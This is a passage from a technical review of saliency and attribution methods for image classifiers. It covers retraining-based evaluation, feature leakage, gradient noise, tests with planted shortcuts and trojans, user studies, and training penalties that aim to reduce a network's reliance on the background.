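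The results were different for networks given *adversarial training*, which alters each training image, within a small limit, in the way that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. DiffROAR was positive for these networks on all four datasets, and it rose as the permitted alteration grew. With 20% of the pixels kept on CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues report scores of about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points for standard versions of three other architectures, and about 15 for adversarially trained versions. The gradients of standard networks therefore usually rank pixels poorly, though not always worse than chance.

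DiffROAR should cancel some of the bias towards compact regions because it takes the difference between two scores for the same map. The bias won't fully cancel if the top-ranked pixels form clumps and the bottom-ranked ones are scattered, or the reverse. Song and colleagues didn't test DiffROAR, so how much this matters is unknown.

### Information in the data and use by the network

A more basic objection to retraining is that the final accuracy belongs to a new network. It measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain, whereas a map is supposed to show what the original network used. Song and colleagues give an example with two features, one that always equals the label and one that is a coin flip. One model relies on the first feature, and another, badly trained, relies on the second. An accurate map marks a different feature for each model. A fake map that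 always marks the first feature gives no information about either model, but it gets a better ROAR score than the accurate map because removing that feature always destroys the information about the label.

Hooker and colleagues offer an experiment in support of retraining that can also be read as support for the objection. They generated data with 16 features. Only four varied with the label, but all 16 contained different amounts of a shared noise. They then made a deliberately wrong ranking that put the other 12 features first. Removing those 12 quickly ruined the accuracy of a linear model that had not been retrained, which made the wrong ranking look right. Retrained models lost no accuracy until removal reached the four informative features.

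But the 12 features were useful to the original model because they measure the shared noise, which the model can then subtract from the other four. Its failure without them was evidence that it used them. A classifier could use a background in the same way. If it estimates a photograph's exposure from the wall behind an object and corrects the object's brightness accordingly, repainting the wall may change its predictions. A retrained network might perform well without the wall, and ROAR would then rate the wall as unimportant.

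Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original. Shah and colleagues add that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither gives direct evidence about one particular network, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset that makes retraining unnecessary.

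### BlockMNIST

Each *BlockMNIST* image consists of two squares of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked vertically in random order. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the *null block*, contains the same pattern of straight and slanted lines for both classes.

Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy on new images. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel in the null block to zero, the predictions stayed the same for almost every image. Yet the input gradients of a ResNet-18 and of a simpler network without convolutions marked both blocks. The gradients of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. The researchers found the same pattern with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

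In a second version, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always in the upper square. The gradients of standard networks then marked the digit and left the null block almost blank. The null block contains the same patch in both versions, so the patch alone can't explain why gradients marked it in the first. The versions differ in whether digits appear in that position in other training images. Shah and colleagues use the term *feature leakage* for this effect, in which the gradient for one image marks places where other images have their useful features.

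The objection to retraining doesn't apply to this result, because the maps and the test of the null block concern the same network. Here the map highlights a background that the network hardly needs, which is the opposite of the error in earlier sections, where maps were blank over backgrounds that decide the prediction. Something similar could happen if cows stand on the left in some photographs and on the right in others. A bright patch of grass in the map may mark a place where a cow could have been, so it doesn't prove that the network uses grass as a shortcut.

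Some later papers attribute leakage to the classifier. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a model giving importance to irrelevant features to gain accuracy, and proposes a training penalty against it. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a classifier relying on uninformative artefacts. The blanking test suggests instead that the fault is in the map, or at least in how people read it.

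The blanking test supports the prediction claim only for one replacement, a black square, and doesn't support the independence claim. A network that must recognise digits in either position would presumably react if a second digit replaced the null patch, so the large derivatives there may correctly reflect that sensitivity. Shah and colleagues accept that such behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but warn that someone who wants to know which part of this image mattered will misread it.

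### The same effect with ten numbers

To prove that leakage can follow from ordinary training, Shah and colleagues simplified the images to lists of ten numbers. The label, +1 or −1, appears at a random position among the first five. The other nine numbers are zero, so the last five positions never contain information about the label.

The theorem covers a more general version with blocks of numbers and a little noise. It applies to a ReLU network with one hidden layer of unlimited width that separates the two classes by the widest possible margin. Under certain conditions, training converges toward this kind of classifier. For every example, there is such a classifier whose gradient is equally large on all the blocks that could contain the signal and zero on the rest. The gradient therefore shows which blocks matter across the dataset, but not which one contains the signal in that example.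 Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as predicted, and all were 100% accurate.

A linear classifier shows why:

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

The sign of f is always the right label. If x₁ = 1 and the rest are zero, all five derivatives are still 1, although only x₁ contributes to the output.

Multiplying by the input corrects this map. The products are 1 for x₁ and 0 for everything else, so x₁, which carries the signal, gets all of the attribution. But, as with dark pixels, the result depends on which value the software stores as zero. If the software adds 1 to every number and the classifier subtracts 5 to compensate, x₁'s share drops from 100% to 2/6, or 33%.

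In BlockMNIST too, if black is stored as zero, multiplying by the input would erase the leaked gradient from the black parts of the null block, but not from the bright lines of the patch.

Adversarial training removes the leakage in the ten-number example, and a short calculation suggests why. If an attacker may change every number by up to 0.35, the sum above can fall from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong label. The network has to ignore small values. Shah and colleagues conjecture that, for stronger attacks, training leads to a classifier proportional to

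f = Σ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)], with i from 1 to 5

in which a number has no effect until its absolute value exceeds one third. They prove that this classifier's gradient is nonzero only at the number that carries the signal. That training actually leads to it remains unproved, although experiments agree with two of its consequences.

The other positions can still change the prediction despite the cleaner map. Starting from x₁ = 1, changing x₂ and x₃ from 0 to −1 flips the predicted label for both classifiers. The standard classifier's gradient partly shows this sensitivity, but the adversarially trained classifier's gradient is zero at x₂ and x₃, much like the derivative over a saturated background.

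### Do other attribution methods leak?

Shah and colleagues also mapped their BlockMNIST networks with five other methods: integrated gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad, and *occlusion*, which covers small squares of the image one at a time and records how the output changes. All five marked the null block as well as the digit, and in some ResNet-18 maps LRP marked only the null block. The methods marked only the digit on BlockMNIST-Top and in the adversarially trained networks, except for LRP on the ResNet-18 in both cases.

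The occlusion result is the most surprising because that method directly measures changes in the output. Its marks mean that covering parts of the patch changed the output, even though blanking the whole patch rarely changed the predicted class. The null block may therefore have some influence on the logits, but the maps have no common scale, so they don't show whether this influence is large enough to matter.

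The experiment didn't include gradient times input. But integrated gradients also multiplies by the input, and LRP can reduce to gradient times input in ReLU networks, so gradient times input probably has the same problem. The closest direct test used DiffROAR and ranked pixels by their derivative multiplied by the sign of the pixel value. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this ranking did better than absolute gradients when less than half of the pixels were kept. For a standard network on Fashion MNIST, it did no better than a random ranking. Multiplying by the input can therefore help, but the evidence for the full product is indirect because this test used only the input's sign.

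### Why gradients are noisy

Leakage puts attribution in meaningful but irrelevant places. Gradients of deep networks also contain fine-grained noise, with large positive and negative values side by side. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) traces some of this noise to depth. As a standard ReLU network gets deeper, its gradients become more like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. The skip connections in ResNets greatly reduce the problem.

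That analysis applies to untrained networks. Shah and colleagues compared gradients before and after training on four datasets and found correlations below 0.01. Noise left over from the initial weights therefore probably doesn't explain the poor gradients of trained networks.

The architecture is a more likely source of the fine-grained noise. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) found checkerboard patterns in the gradients of ResNet-50 after *max-pooling*, an operation that shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values. The backward pass sends the whole derivative to the position of that largest value and zero to its neighbours. Average-pooling divides the derivative among all the positions, which gives a smoother result. Untrained networks showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced the noise.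 *Striding*, which shrinks a layer by skipping positions, also contributes.

Muzellec and colleagues remove the noise with a filter that keeps only the broader patterns in the gradient. For each network and method, they choose the filter strength that maximises a faithfulness score on one set of photographs, then report results on another. To compute the score, they add the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image and, in a separate test, remove them from the original. A map scores higher the faster the predicted probability rises in the first test and falls in the second. On ResNet-50, filtering raised the score from 0.20 to 0.26 for gradient times input and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. Gradient times input stayed at 0.36 on a second measure, which they consider biased towards fine detail.

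The filter may reveal a signal hidden by noise, but its strength is chosen to raise the score, and Song and colleagues showed that blurring can raise scores on related tests without adding information. Filtering also doesn't fix a method that fails the randomization checks.

Smoothing can greatly change the foreground share. Suppose an object has 2,000 pixels with a derivative of 2, and the background has 8,000 pixels whose derivatives alternate between +1 and −1. If every pixel value is 1, the share is 4,000/12,000, or 33%. Averaging each pair of neighbouring derivatives reduces the background to zero and raises the share to 100%. The smoothed map correctly suggests that slightly brightening the whole background evenly would not change the logit. But a new background with a fine checkerboard texture could have a large effect, and only the unsmoothed map indicates this.

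### Adversarial training with smoothing inside the network

Smoothing can also happen inside the network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combined adversarial training with a layer near the start of the network that blurs its internal values. The paper compared standard networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with the blurring layer. It used 1,000 test images per dataset, all classified correctly by all three. The table gives the results for the plain input gradient, with the networks in that order.

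| Measure | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (all test images) | 89.9% / 79.9% / 80.3% | 90.9% / 80.5% / 80.8% | 96.3% / 70.8% / 66.6% |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Output stability (lower is better) | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Sparsity measures how concentrated the attribution is on a few pixels. Output stability compares changes in the map with changes in the logits, so a high value means the map can change while the logits barely do. Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable by this measure. The blurring layer recovered some of the stability, though almost none on CIFAR-10, and the maps from standard networks were still the most stable. In a separate test with noisy images, both changes to training made the maps more stable.

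They measured faithfulness with ROAD, where higher scores are better. With both changes to training, the plain gradient's score rose from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette and from 0.20 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10, but barely changed on Fashion MNIST. ROAD is also one of the tests that give higher scores to blurred maps. For integrated gradients, which is closer to gradient times input, the score on Fashion MNIST fell from 0.32 for the standard network to 0.28 with adversarial training and blurring. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.42 to 0.49.

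Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map made them trust the classification rose from 2.02 for standard networks to 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with the blurring layer added. Some students praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility. None of these measures tests whether the networks relied on the background.

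Adversarial training also produces a different classifier, whose accuracy on ImageNette is about 25 percentage points lower. A clean map from an adversarially trained network is therefore no evidence about a standard network that a hospital already uses.

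## Do the maps reveal a background shortcut planted on purpose?

In BlockMNIST, gradient maps marked a patch that the network hardly needed. The opposite test is to train a network that is known to rely on the background and check whether its maps mark the background. This test can't be done with ordinary photographs, because nobody knows which parts of them the network uses. Researchers often score maps on such photographs by whether the brightest pixel lies on the object. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, point out that scoring maps this way means assuming a well-trained network uses the object. A map that marked the object would therefore score well even if the network relied on the background.

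Some researchers build the shortcut or the network themselves. Bassi and colleagues, for example, tested the ISNet by adding geometric shapes to images as shortcuts.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted photographed birds onto sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network could also sort pictures of empty sky from empty bamboo with 97% accuracy. It could therefore classify the images from the background alone, although it may have used the animals as well.

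The team made maps with 15 methods and used SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity score, to compare them with two reference maps. The first reference is white over the background and black over the animal. The second is the first multiplied by the network's map of the same background without an animal. The table shows average scores over 190 images for six of the methods.

| Method | First reference | Second reference |
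|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Plain input gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

Random noise scores almost zero, so Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify this shortcut. Even Guided Backprop identified it, although its maps barely depend on the weights of a network's upper layers.

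These scores alone don't show that the maps detect the shortcut. That would also require maps of the same images from a network that doesn't use it. The second reference comes from the same method applied to the same background. Since gradient times input tends to copy the picture, the two maps might have matched even if the network had ignored the background. The first reference avoids that problem, but the score depends heavily on how the values are scaled. Squaring SmoothGrad's values doesn't change their order by absolute size, but it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.063.

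### When the user doesn't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only in the pre-puberty class.

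They first measured whether each network relied on its signal by adding the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the signal's class. A network counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

The study didn't include gradient times input. Its closest method is integrated gradients with a black baseline. The table gives SSIM scores for the tag, in the order hands, knees and dogs. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

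| Comparison | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged images: map of a network that relies on the tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 |
| Tagged images: map of a normal network, against the ideal map | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |
| Untagged images: maps of the two networks, against each other | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 |

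The first row shows that the maps pick out a visible tag when the network uses it, but the scores in the second row are often nearly as high. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better in the network that did not rely on the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have had little reason to conclude that the network relied on it rather than that it did not. Integrated gradients separated the two networks best on hands, with 0.67 against 0.46.

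The third row represents a user who has never heard of the tag and inspects images without one. Guided Backprop then gives similar maps for both networks, so nothing looks wrong. The other two methods give maps that differ a good deal, but this doesn't help much in practice because the user has no normal network to compare with. Two normal networks trained from different starting weights might also give maps that differ this much.

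Adebayo and colleagues explain that to find the tag, a user has to choose images that contain it and compute the map for the class it predicts. Someone who already suspects the tag can do both, but anyone else would do so only by luck.

The blurred background was hard to find even for a user who knew about it. The plain gradient's similarity to the ideal map was 0.21 for hands, 0.13 for knees and 0.29 for dogs, and integrated gradients did about the same. Of the three signals, blur is the closest to what people mean by the background when they say a classifier ignores it, since it covers everything outside the object. Blur may be hard to find because it removes fine detail across many pixels, so no single pixel stands out.

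### What people do with the maps

A map that shows a shortcut helps only if its reader draws the right conclusion. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, most of whom had some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated each classifier from 1 (definitely not ready to sell) to 5 (definitely ready). One classifier had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees.

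With plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for the one with the shortcut. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both, and the average was slightly higher for the classifier with the shortcut (3.05 against 2.81). The team chose integrated gradients to represent the methods that approximate gradient times input, so this discouraging result is the most relevant one for such maps.

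The testers firmly rejected classifiers that were trained on random labels or had lost the weights of their top layer, mainly because the predictions were wrong. They seldom mentioned the maps. Predictions probably helped them little with the shortcut classifier, because the test photographs also had the planted backgrounds. Most testers noticed that its maps highlighted something unexpected, but some of them still recommended it.

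The 2022 study repeated the exercise with 200 people and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues also included a control group that saw predictions without any explanation. The median ratings for the classifier with the shortcut were:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
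| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad maps made people a little more cautious than predictions alone, but the warning made no difference to their median rating. The only group that rejected the classifier had both the warning and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names. TCAV can't find a shortcut nobody has thought of, because the user has to supply example images of it first.

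### A white square on every car

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a small classroom experiment with a much clearer result. The networks had to tell cats from cars in CIFAR-10 photographs, with 300 training images per class. Birchfield put a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every training image of a car, then trained one network on the altered set and another on the original images for comparison.

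The network trained with the square was right on 98.0% of test images that had the square and on 63.0% of those without it. The other network scored 83.5% and 86.5%. Birchfield then counted how often the highest point of a map fell inside the square, or where the square would have been:

| Network | Test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | Marked | 0% | 0% |
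| Trained with the square | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Clean | 56% | 92% |

The square covers 2.4% of the image, so these rates are far above chance. In the last row, the maps often pointed to the corner even though no square was there. The derivative is large there because whitening the corner would push the network towards "car". This effect resembles the feature leakage in BlockMNIST, but here it reveals the shortcut.

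Birchfield didn't test gradient times input, and a white square is an easy case for it because, if white is stored as 1, multiplying by the image leaves the derivatives in the square unchanged. On clean images, the product would shrink where the corner of the photograph is dark. If the software stores black as 0, a black square would disappear from the map, like the black boxes in Brocki and Chung's experiment.

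### Hidden triggers

A *trojan* is a behaviour that someone plants in a network by tampering with its training data, so that a particular trigger produces a chosen output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used trojans to test 16 attribution methods, including gradient times input. They pasted small pictures at random positions into a few ImageNet training photographs and changed those photographs' labels. One trigger, a smiley face, made the network classify 95.8% of the images containing it as "bullfrog", whatever else they showed.

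They planted the same triggers in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 and made maps for 100 photographs that each contained a trigger. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask of the trigger, and ran the same test on an edge detector.

Only occlusion, which covers the image square by square, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient and four methods that alter the image did modestly better than it on average, but gradient times input did not. The triggers controlled the output almost every time, so this is a clear case of maps failing to show something the network used.

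However, the scoring may be somewhat unfair to gradient times input. The maps had values from −1 to 1, so a map with all its attribution on the trigger, half positive and half negative, would have a correlation of about zero with the mask. A foreground share, which adds up absolute values, would give the same map a perfect score.

An earlier analysis of the benchmark used the average distance between map and mask instead. By that measure, all the methods except occlusion almost always did worse than a blank map. A blank map is hard to beat on this measure, though, because the trigger covers only about 8% of the image, so the blank map's average error is only 0.08. A map that marked the trigger perfectly but had faint noise averaging 0.1 everywhere else would have an error of 0.09.

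Occlusion's success may not carry over to whole backgrounds either. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion struggles with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that work together. A background that fills most of the frame is a very large feature, and covering one small square of grass may leave plenty of grass for the network to use.

### Highlighting things that don't matter

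These tests planted an important feature and checked whether the maps highlighted it. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, also checked whether maps highlight unimportant features. They made 100,000 images by pasting objects from ten classes onto scenes from ten classes in every combination. They then trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

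Each network needed only its own part of the image. The object network was right on 91.1% of the full images, 93.1% when grey replaced the scene, and 9.7% when the object was missing. The scene network was right on 94.0% of the full images, 95.5% without the objects, and 9.8% with the objects against grey. The scene network's maps should therefore be dark over the pasted object, as an object classifier's should be over the background.

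Yang and Kim tested for false positives by adding a picture of a dog to a scene and adjusting its pixels until the network's logits were almost the same as without it, though the dog was still plainly visible. They counted an error if the average attribution in that region changed by more than 10%. Most methods, but not Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, failed on over 80% of images. Yang and Kim note that gradient times input and integrated gradients are likely to react to the dog because they depend directly on the pixel values, and they question whether to multiply by the image at all.

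The 80% figure probably overstates how often the maps were wrong. Suppose that half of the dog raises the logit by 4 and the other half lowers it by 4. The whole dog leaves the logit unchanged, but it still matters, because removing either half would change the logit. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so an accurate map would still show 4 in that region and count as an error. The test also unfairly favors the plain gradient. In a linear classifier, the gradient map is the same for every image, so it would pass no matter what anyone added to the image.

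They also tested whether attribution to a feature rises and falls with the network's reliance on it. They trained a series of scene networks on images with dogs in one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten. Removing the dog from bamboo forest images lowered accuracy from 97% to 78% when dogs appeared only in that class, but only from 95% to 93% when they appeared in every class. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog followed this pattern closely, but the attributions of the other saliency maps changed much less. The amount of attribution on a background feature is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. Li and colleagues later expanded the dataset to 80 object classes and 100 scene classes and found that no method was best on every measure, though they didn't test gradient times input.

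### Regions that cannot matter

A network can be wired so that we know which parts of an image affect an output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, passed each through the network separately and gave each its own output. Each output has no connection to the other three photographs, so it is exactly independent of them.

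Gradient times input put essentially no attribution on the disconnected photographs, because the derivatives there are zero. The other methods based on input gradients did equally well. But when the photograph in the opposite corner showed the same class, Grad-CAM highlighted it too, because Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, which discards the information about which photograph they came from.

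By contrast, with an ordinary network that processes the whole grid at once, positive attribution in the gradient-based maps was nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Some of the attribution outside may be accurate, since a dog in one corner can affect the score for a different breed in another corner, but much of it looks like the fine-grained noise common in gradients.

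Heavy blurring concentrated the gradient times input maps on the correct photograph in VGG-11, but not in ResNet-18 or in a VGG-11 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalization makes the signs of the gradient-input products nearly random and leaves the useful information in its biases, which gradient times input omits.

### Why a lit background tells more than a dark one

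As the wiring experiment illustrates, attribution on the background refutes the independence claim for the logit being explained, but a blank background does not establish it. If a pixel's product is not zero, its derivative isn't zero either, so some small change to that pixel changes the logit. But the product can be zero even when the logit depends on the pixel. Almost no ordinary classifier satisfies the independence claim anyway, so it is more useful to ask how much a map should change one's opinion about whether a shortcut affects predictions.

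Birchfield's figures allow a rough calculation for the plain gradient. Suppose a network is equally likely to have learned the corner shortcut or not, and assume that maps from a network without the shortcut never peak in the corner. A single map that peaks in the corner then shows that the network has learned the shortcut. If the map of a clean image peaks elsewhere, the probability of the shortcut falls only from 50% to 31%, because 44% of the shortcut network's maps of clean images also peak elsewhere. If the image contains the square, a peak elsewhere lowers the probability to 4%.

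So a clean map can be good evidence when the suspected signal is in the image and the method has been shown to reveal signals of that kind. People who present clean maps of ordinary photographs usually don't know whether either condition holds. The blur and trojan experiments show that the second is hard to meet, since many methods missed signals that were present and changed most predictions.

A bright background is also limited evidence of a shortcut. In the 2022 study, maps marked the hospital tag in networks where adding it changed fewer than 10% of predictions. A bright background is therefore a reason to run an experiment, such as removing the tag and checking the output, rather than a finding in itself. A false lead wastes one experiment, but a misleading clean map can do far more harm because people may conclude that no experiment is needed.

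## What happens when a network is trained or altered to produce clean maps?

The experiments so far mostly used maps to inspect finished networks. Developers can also use maps during training, by including a penalty for background attribution in the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. A network trained this way will usually have cleaner maps, but it may not rely less on the background.

### Penalising input gradients

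Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the input gradient. Leaving aside a standard penalty on large weights, their method, known as RRR, minimises

loss = classification loss + λ · Σᵢ (∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

where i runs over the background pixels, pₖ is the network's probability for class k, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Only training requires the masks.

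With two classes, the derivative inside the brackets equals (1 − 2p₁)(∂z₁/∂xᵢ − ∂z₂/∂xᵢ), where z₁ and z₂ are the logits. The penalty therefore applies to the gradient of the difference between the logits, so it still covers a background that affects only the rival class's logit. But the penalty vanishes when both classes have a probability of one half, whatever the logits' gradients are.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, which adds a 4-by-4-pixel grey patch to a random corner of each digit image. The patch's shade identified the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network with two hidden layers scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same architecture scored 96% on ordinary MNIST test images, and penalising gradients in the patches raised the Decoy MNIST test score to about the same level. This is good evidence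 that the penalty worked, because it is based on the network's accuracy when the patches changed rather than on its maps.

The penalty didn't guarantee that result, because it only makes the output flat around each training image. Larger changes to the background can still affect the output, as in the earlier saturation example. In Decoy MNIST, the shades for neighbouring digits were 25 brightness levels apart. A network's output could be flat around each of the ten training shades but jump between them. Its gradient in the patch would then be zero on every training image, yet it could still use the patch to identify the digit. The test accuracy shows that this small network didn't learn such a solution, but a larger one might.

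Choosing λ is also difficult because developers normally choose such settings by accuracy on held-out images, which usually contain the same shortcut as the training set. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the classification loss are about the same size. At much higher values, their network did no better than guessing.

### Why shrinking every gradient satisfies the penalty

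RRR penalises the absolute size of the background gradient, regardless of the foreground gradient. Suppose that the difference between two logits has a derivative of 2 with respect to both an object pixel and a background pixel. Dividing both logits by 10 reduces both derivatives to 0.2 and the penalty to at most a hundredth of its former value. The predicted class stays the same, and the background pixel still matters as much as the object pixel. The classification loss discourages this change somewhat, because smaller logits mean less confident predictions, but a large λ can outweigh that effect.

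The ISNet, the classifier that Bassi and colleagues designed, uses a relative penalty on ε-LRP maps instead:

loss = (1 − P) · classification loss + P · map loss

P is a number between 0 and 1. With the usual settings, the main part of the map loss is the average of ln(1 + r) over all maps, where

r = pooled absolute attribution in the background ÷ average absolute attribution in the foreground

The pooling can give extra weight to the strongest background pixels, so that a small bright spot still counts when most of the background is dark. Dividing all the logits by 10 divides both the numerator and denominator of r by 10, so r doesn't change. A network could still lower r by inflating the foreground attribution, so the map loss has another term that grows when the total foreground attribution leaves a preset range. That term also prevents the network from satisfying the penalty with an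 empty map.

The ISNet applies its penalty to a map for every class, because the background can affect the classification through another class's logit. Training time therefore grows with the number of classes. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of maps to one or two per image. One version maps the log odds of a single class, which depend on all the logits.

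### Shapes that give away the label

To compare the penalties, Bassi and colleagues added a white square, circle or triangle to the background of each image, depending on its label. They used photographs of three dog breeds, chest X-rays of normal lungs, pneumonia and COVID-19, and photographs of faces labelled for smiling, rosy cheeks and high cheekbones. They then tested each trained network on images with the usual shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes that matched the wrong label.

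One of the networks, called ISNet Grad*Input, kept the ISNet loss but replaced the LRP maps with gradient times input. Another used GAIN, a method that trains a network on its Grad-CAM maps. The table gives average F1 scores for usual, absent and swapped shapes, in that order. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

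| Maps penalised in training | Dogs (VGG-19) | X-rays (DenseNet121) | Faces (DenseNet121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 / 0.419 / 0.071 | 0.775 / 0.434 / 0.195 | 0.974 / 0.641 / 0.398 |
| Gradient times input | 0.550 / 0.545 / 0.545 | 0.542 / 0.544 / 0.417 | 0.496 / 0.499 / 0.503 |
| Input gradient (RRR) | 0.851 / 0.548 / 0.299 | 0.464 / 0.458 / 0.426 | 0.794 / 0.770 / 0.557 |
| LRP (ISNet) | 0.548 / 0.553 / 0.548 | 0.775 / 0.775 / 0.775 | 0.807 / 0.807 / 0.807 |
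| Grad-CAM (GAIN) | 0.935 / 0.445 / 0.100 | 0.410 / 0.306 / 0.219 | 0.886 / 0.773 / 0.633 |

The ordinary dog classifier relied on the shapes. Of 201 test images, it classified 192 correctly with the usual shapes, 89 without shapes and 10 with swapped shapes. Training with a penalty on gradient times input maps removed this dependence almost completely. The resulting scores of about 0.55 match the 0.556 of an ordinary classifier trained without the shapes, so the penalty doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy on the dogs themselves.

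The method failed with DenseNet121, a much deeper network. Bassi and colleagues tried several settings, but the map loss stayed high and unstable. On X-rays, swapping the shapes lowered the F1 score from 0.542 to 0.417. On faces, the scores hardly changed between tests, but without shapes the network scored only 0.499, compared with 0.641 for the ordinary classifier. The scores may have been steady only because the network had learned little about faces.

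Bassi and colleagues blame the noisy gradients of very deep networks, which give training an unreliable target. The ε in LRP reduces this noise. In their preliminary tests, gradient times input training also failed to converge with DenseNet121 on the dog images, which suggests that the problem was the architecture rather than the X-rays or faces. DenseNet121's batch normalization may contribute too, since Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalization makes the signs of gradient-input products nearly random.

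RRR's results fit the argument about shrinking gradients. Raising λ lowered RRR's penalty but didn't reliably reduce the network's use of the shapes. Bassi and colleagues tried values of λ up to 10²⁰, and the three test scores became equal only when the network performed roughly at chance.

The ISNet also did best on X-rays from outside hospitals, with no shapes added. It scored 0.773 for COVID-19 detection, against 0.546 for an ordinary DenseNet121 and 0.550 for RRR. For tuberculosis, the scores were 0.738, 0.566 and 0.663, respectively. These figures are weaker evidence about background use than the results from swapping the shapes, because the patients differ too.

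The group that designed the ISNet ran all these comparisons and chose the settings for the competing methods. Two of its researchers also worked on the follow-up study. The group trained its networks from scratch, but many developers start from a network pretrained on a large image collection, and the ranking could differ for those networks. White shapes also make the test favourable to gradient times input, because the penalty would not discourage a network from using a black shape if black is stored as zero.

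The equal scores support the accuracy claim only for these shapes, because a network could ignore every triangle and still use the grass behind the dog.

### Clean Grad-CAM maps that hide the background

On the dog images, GAIN scored almost the same as the ordinary classifier in all three tests, so it had kept using the shapes. Its Grad-CAM maps showed no attribution on the shapes, but LRP maps of the same networks did. Bassi and colleagues found this in all three GAIN networks and call it *spurious mapping*.

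Grad-CAM makes this possible because it builds its map from a late layer instead of tracing the output back to the pixels. It takes a weighted sum of the layer's grids of values, removes negative results, and stretches the resulting grid over the image. This assumes that a value in the centre of the grid describes the centre of the image. But in VGG-16, each unit in the last convolutional layer receives information from up to 212 pixels in each direction, and the images here are only 224 pixels wide. A network can therefore detect a triangle in the corner and represent it by a value near the centre of the grid, where the map will show it as part of the dog.

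Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for moving information like this, and Bassi and colleagues think it rarely happens there. GAIN does reward it, because a network that moves the information gets a low map loss and can still use the shape to get a low classification loss. Increasing the weight of the map loss up to 10,000 didn't close the gap between the tests, and neither did keeping the negative values or penalising the maps of all classes.

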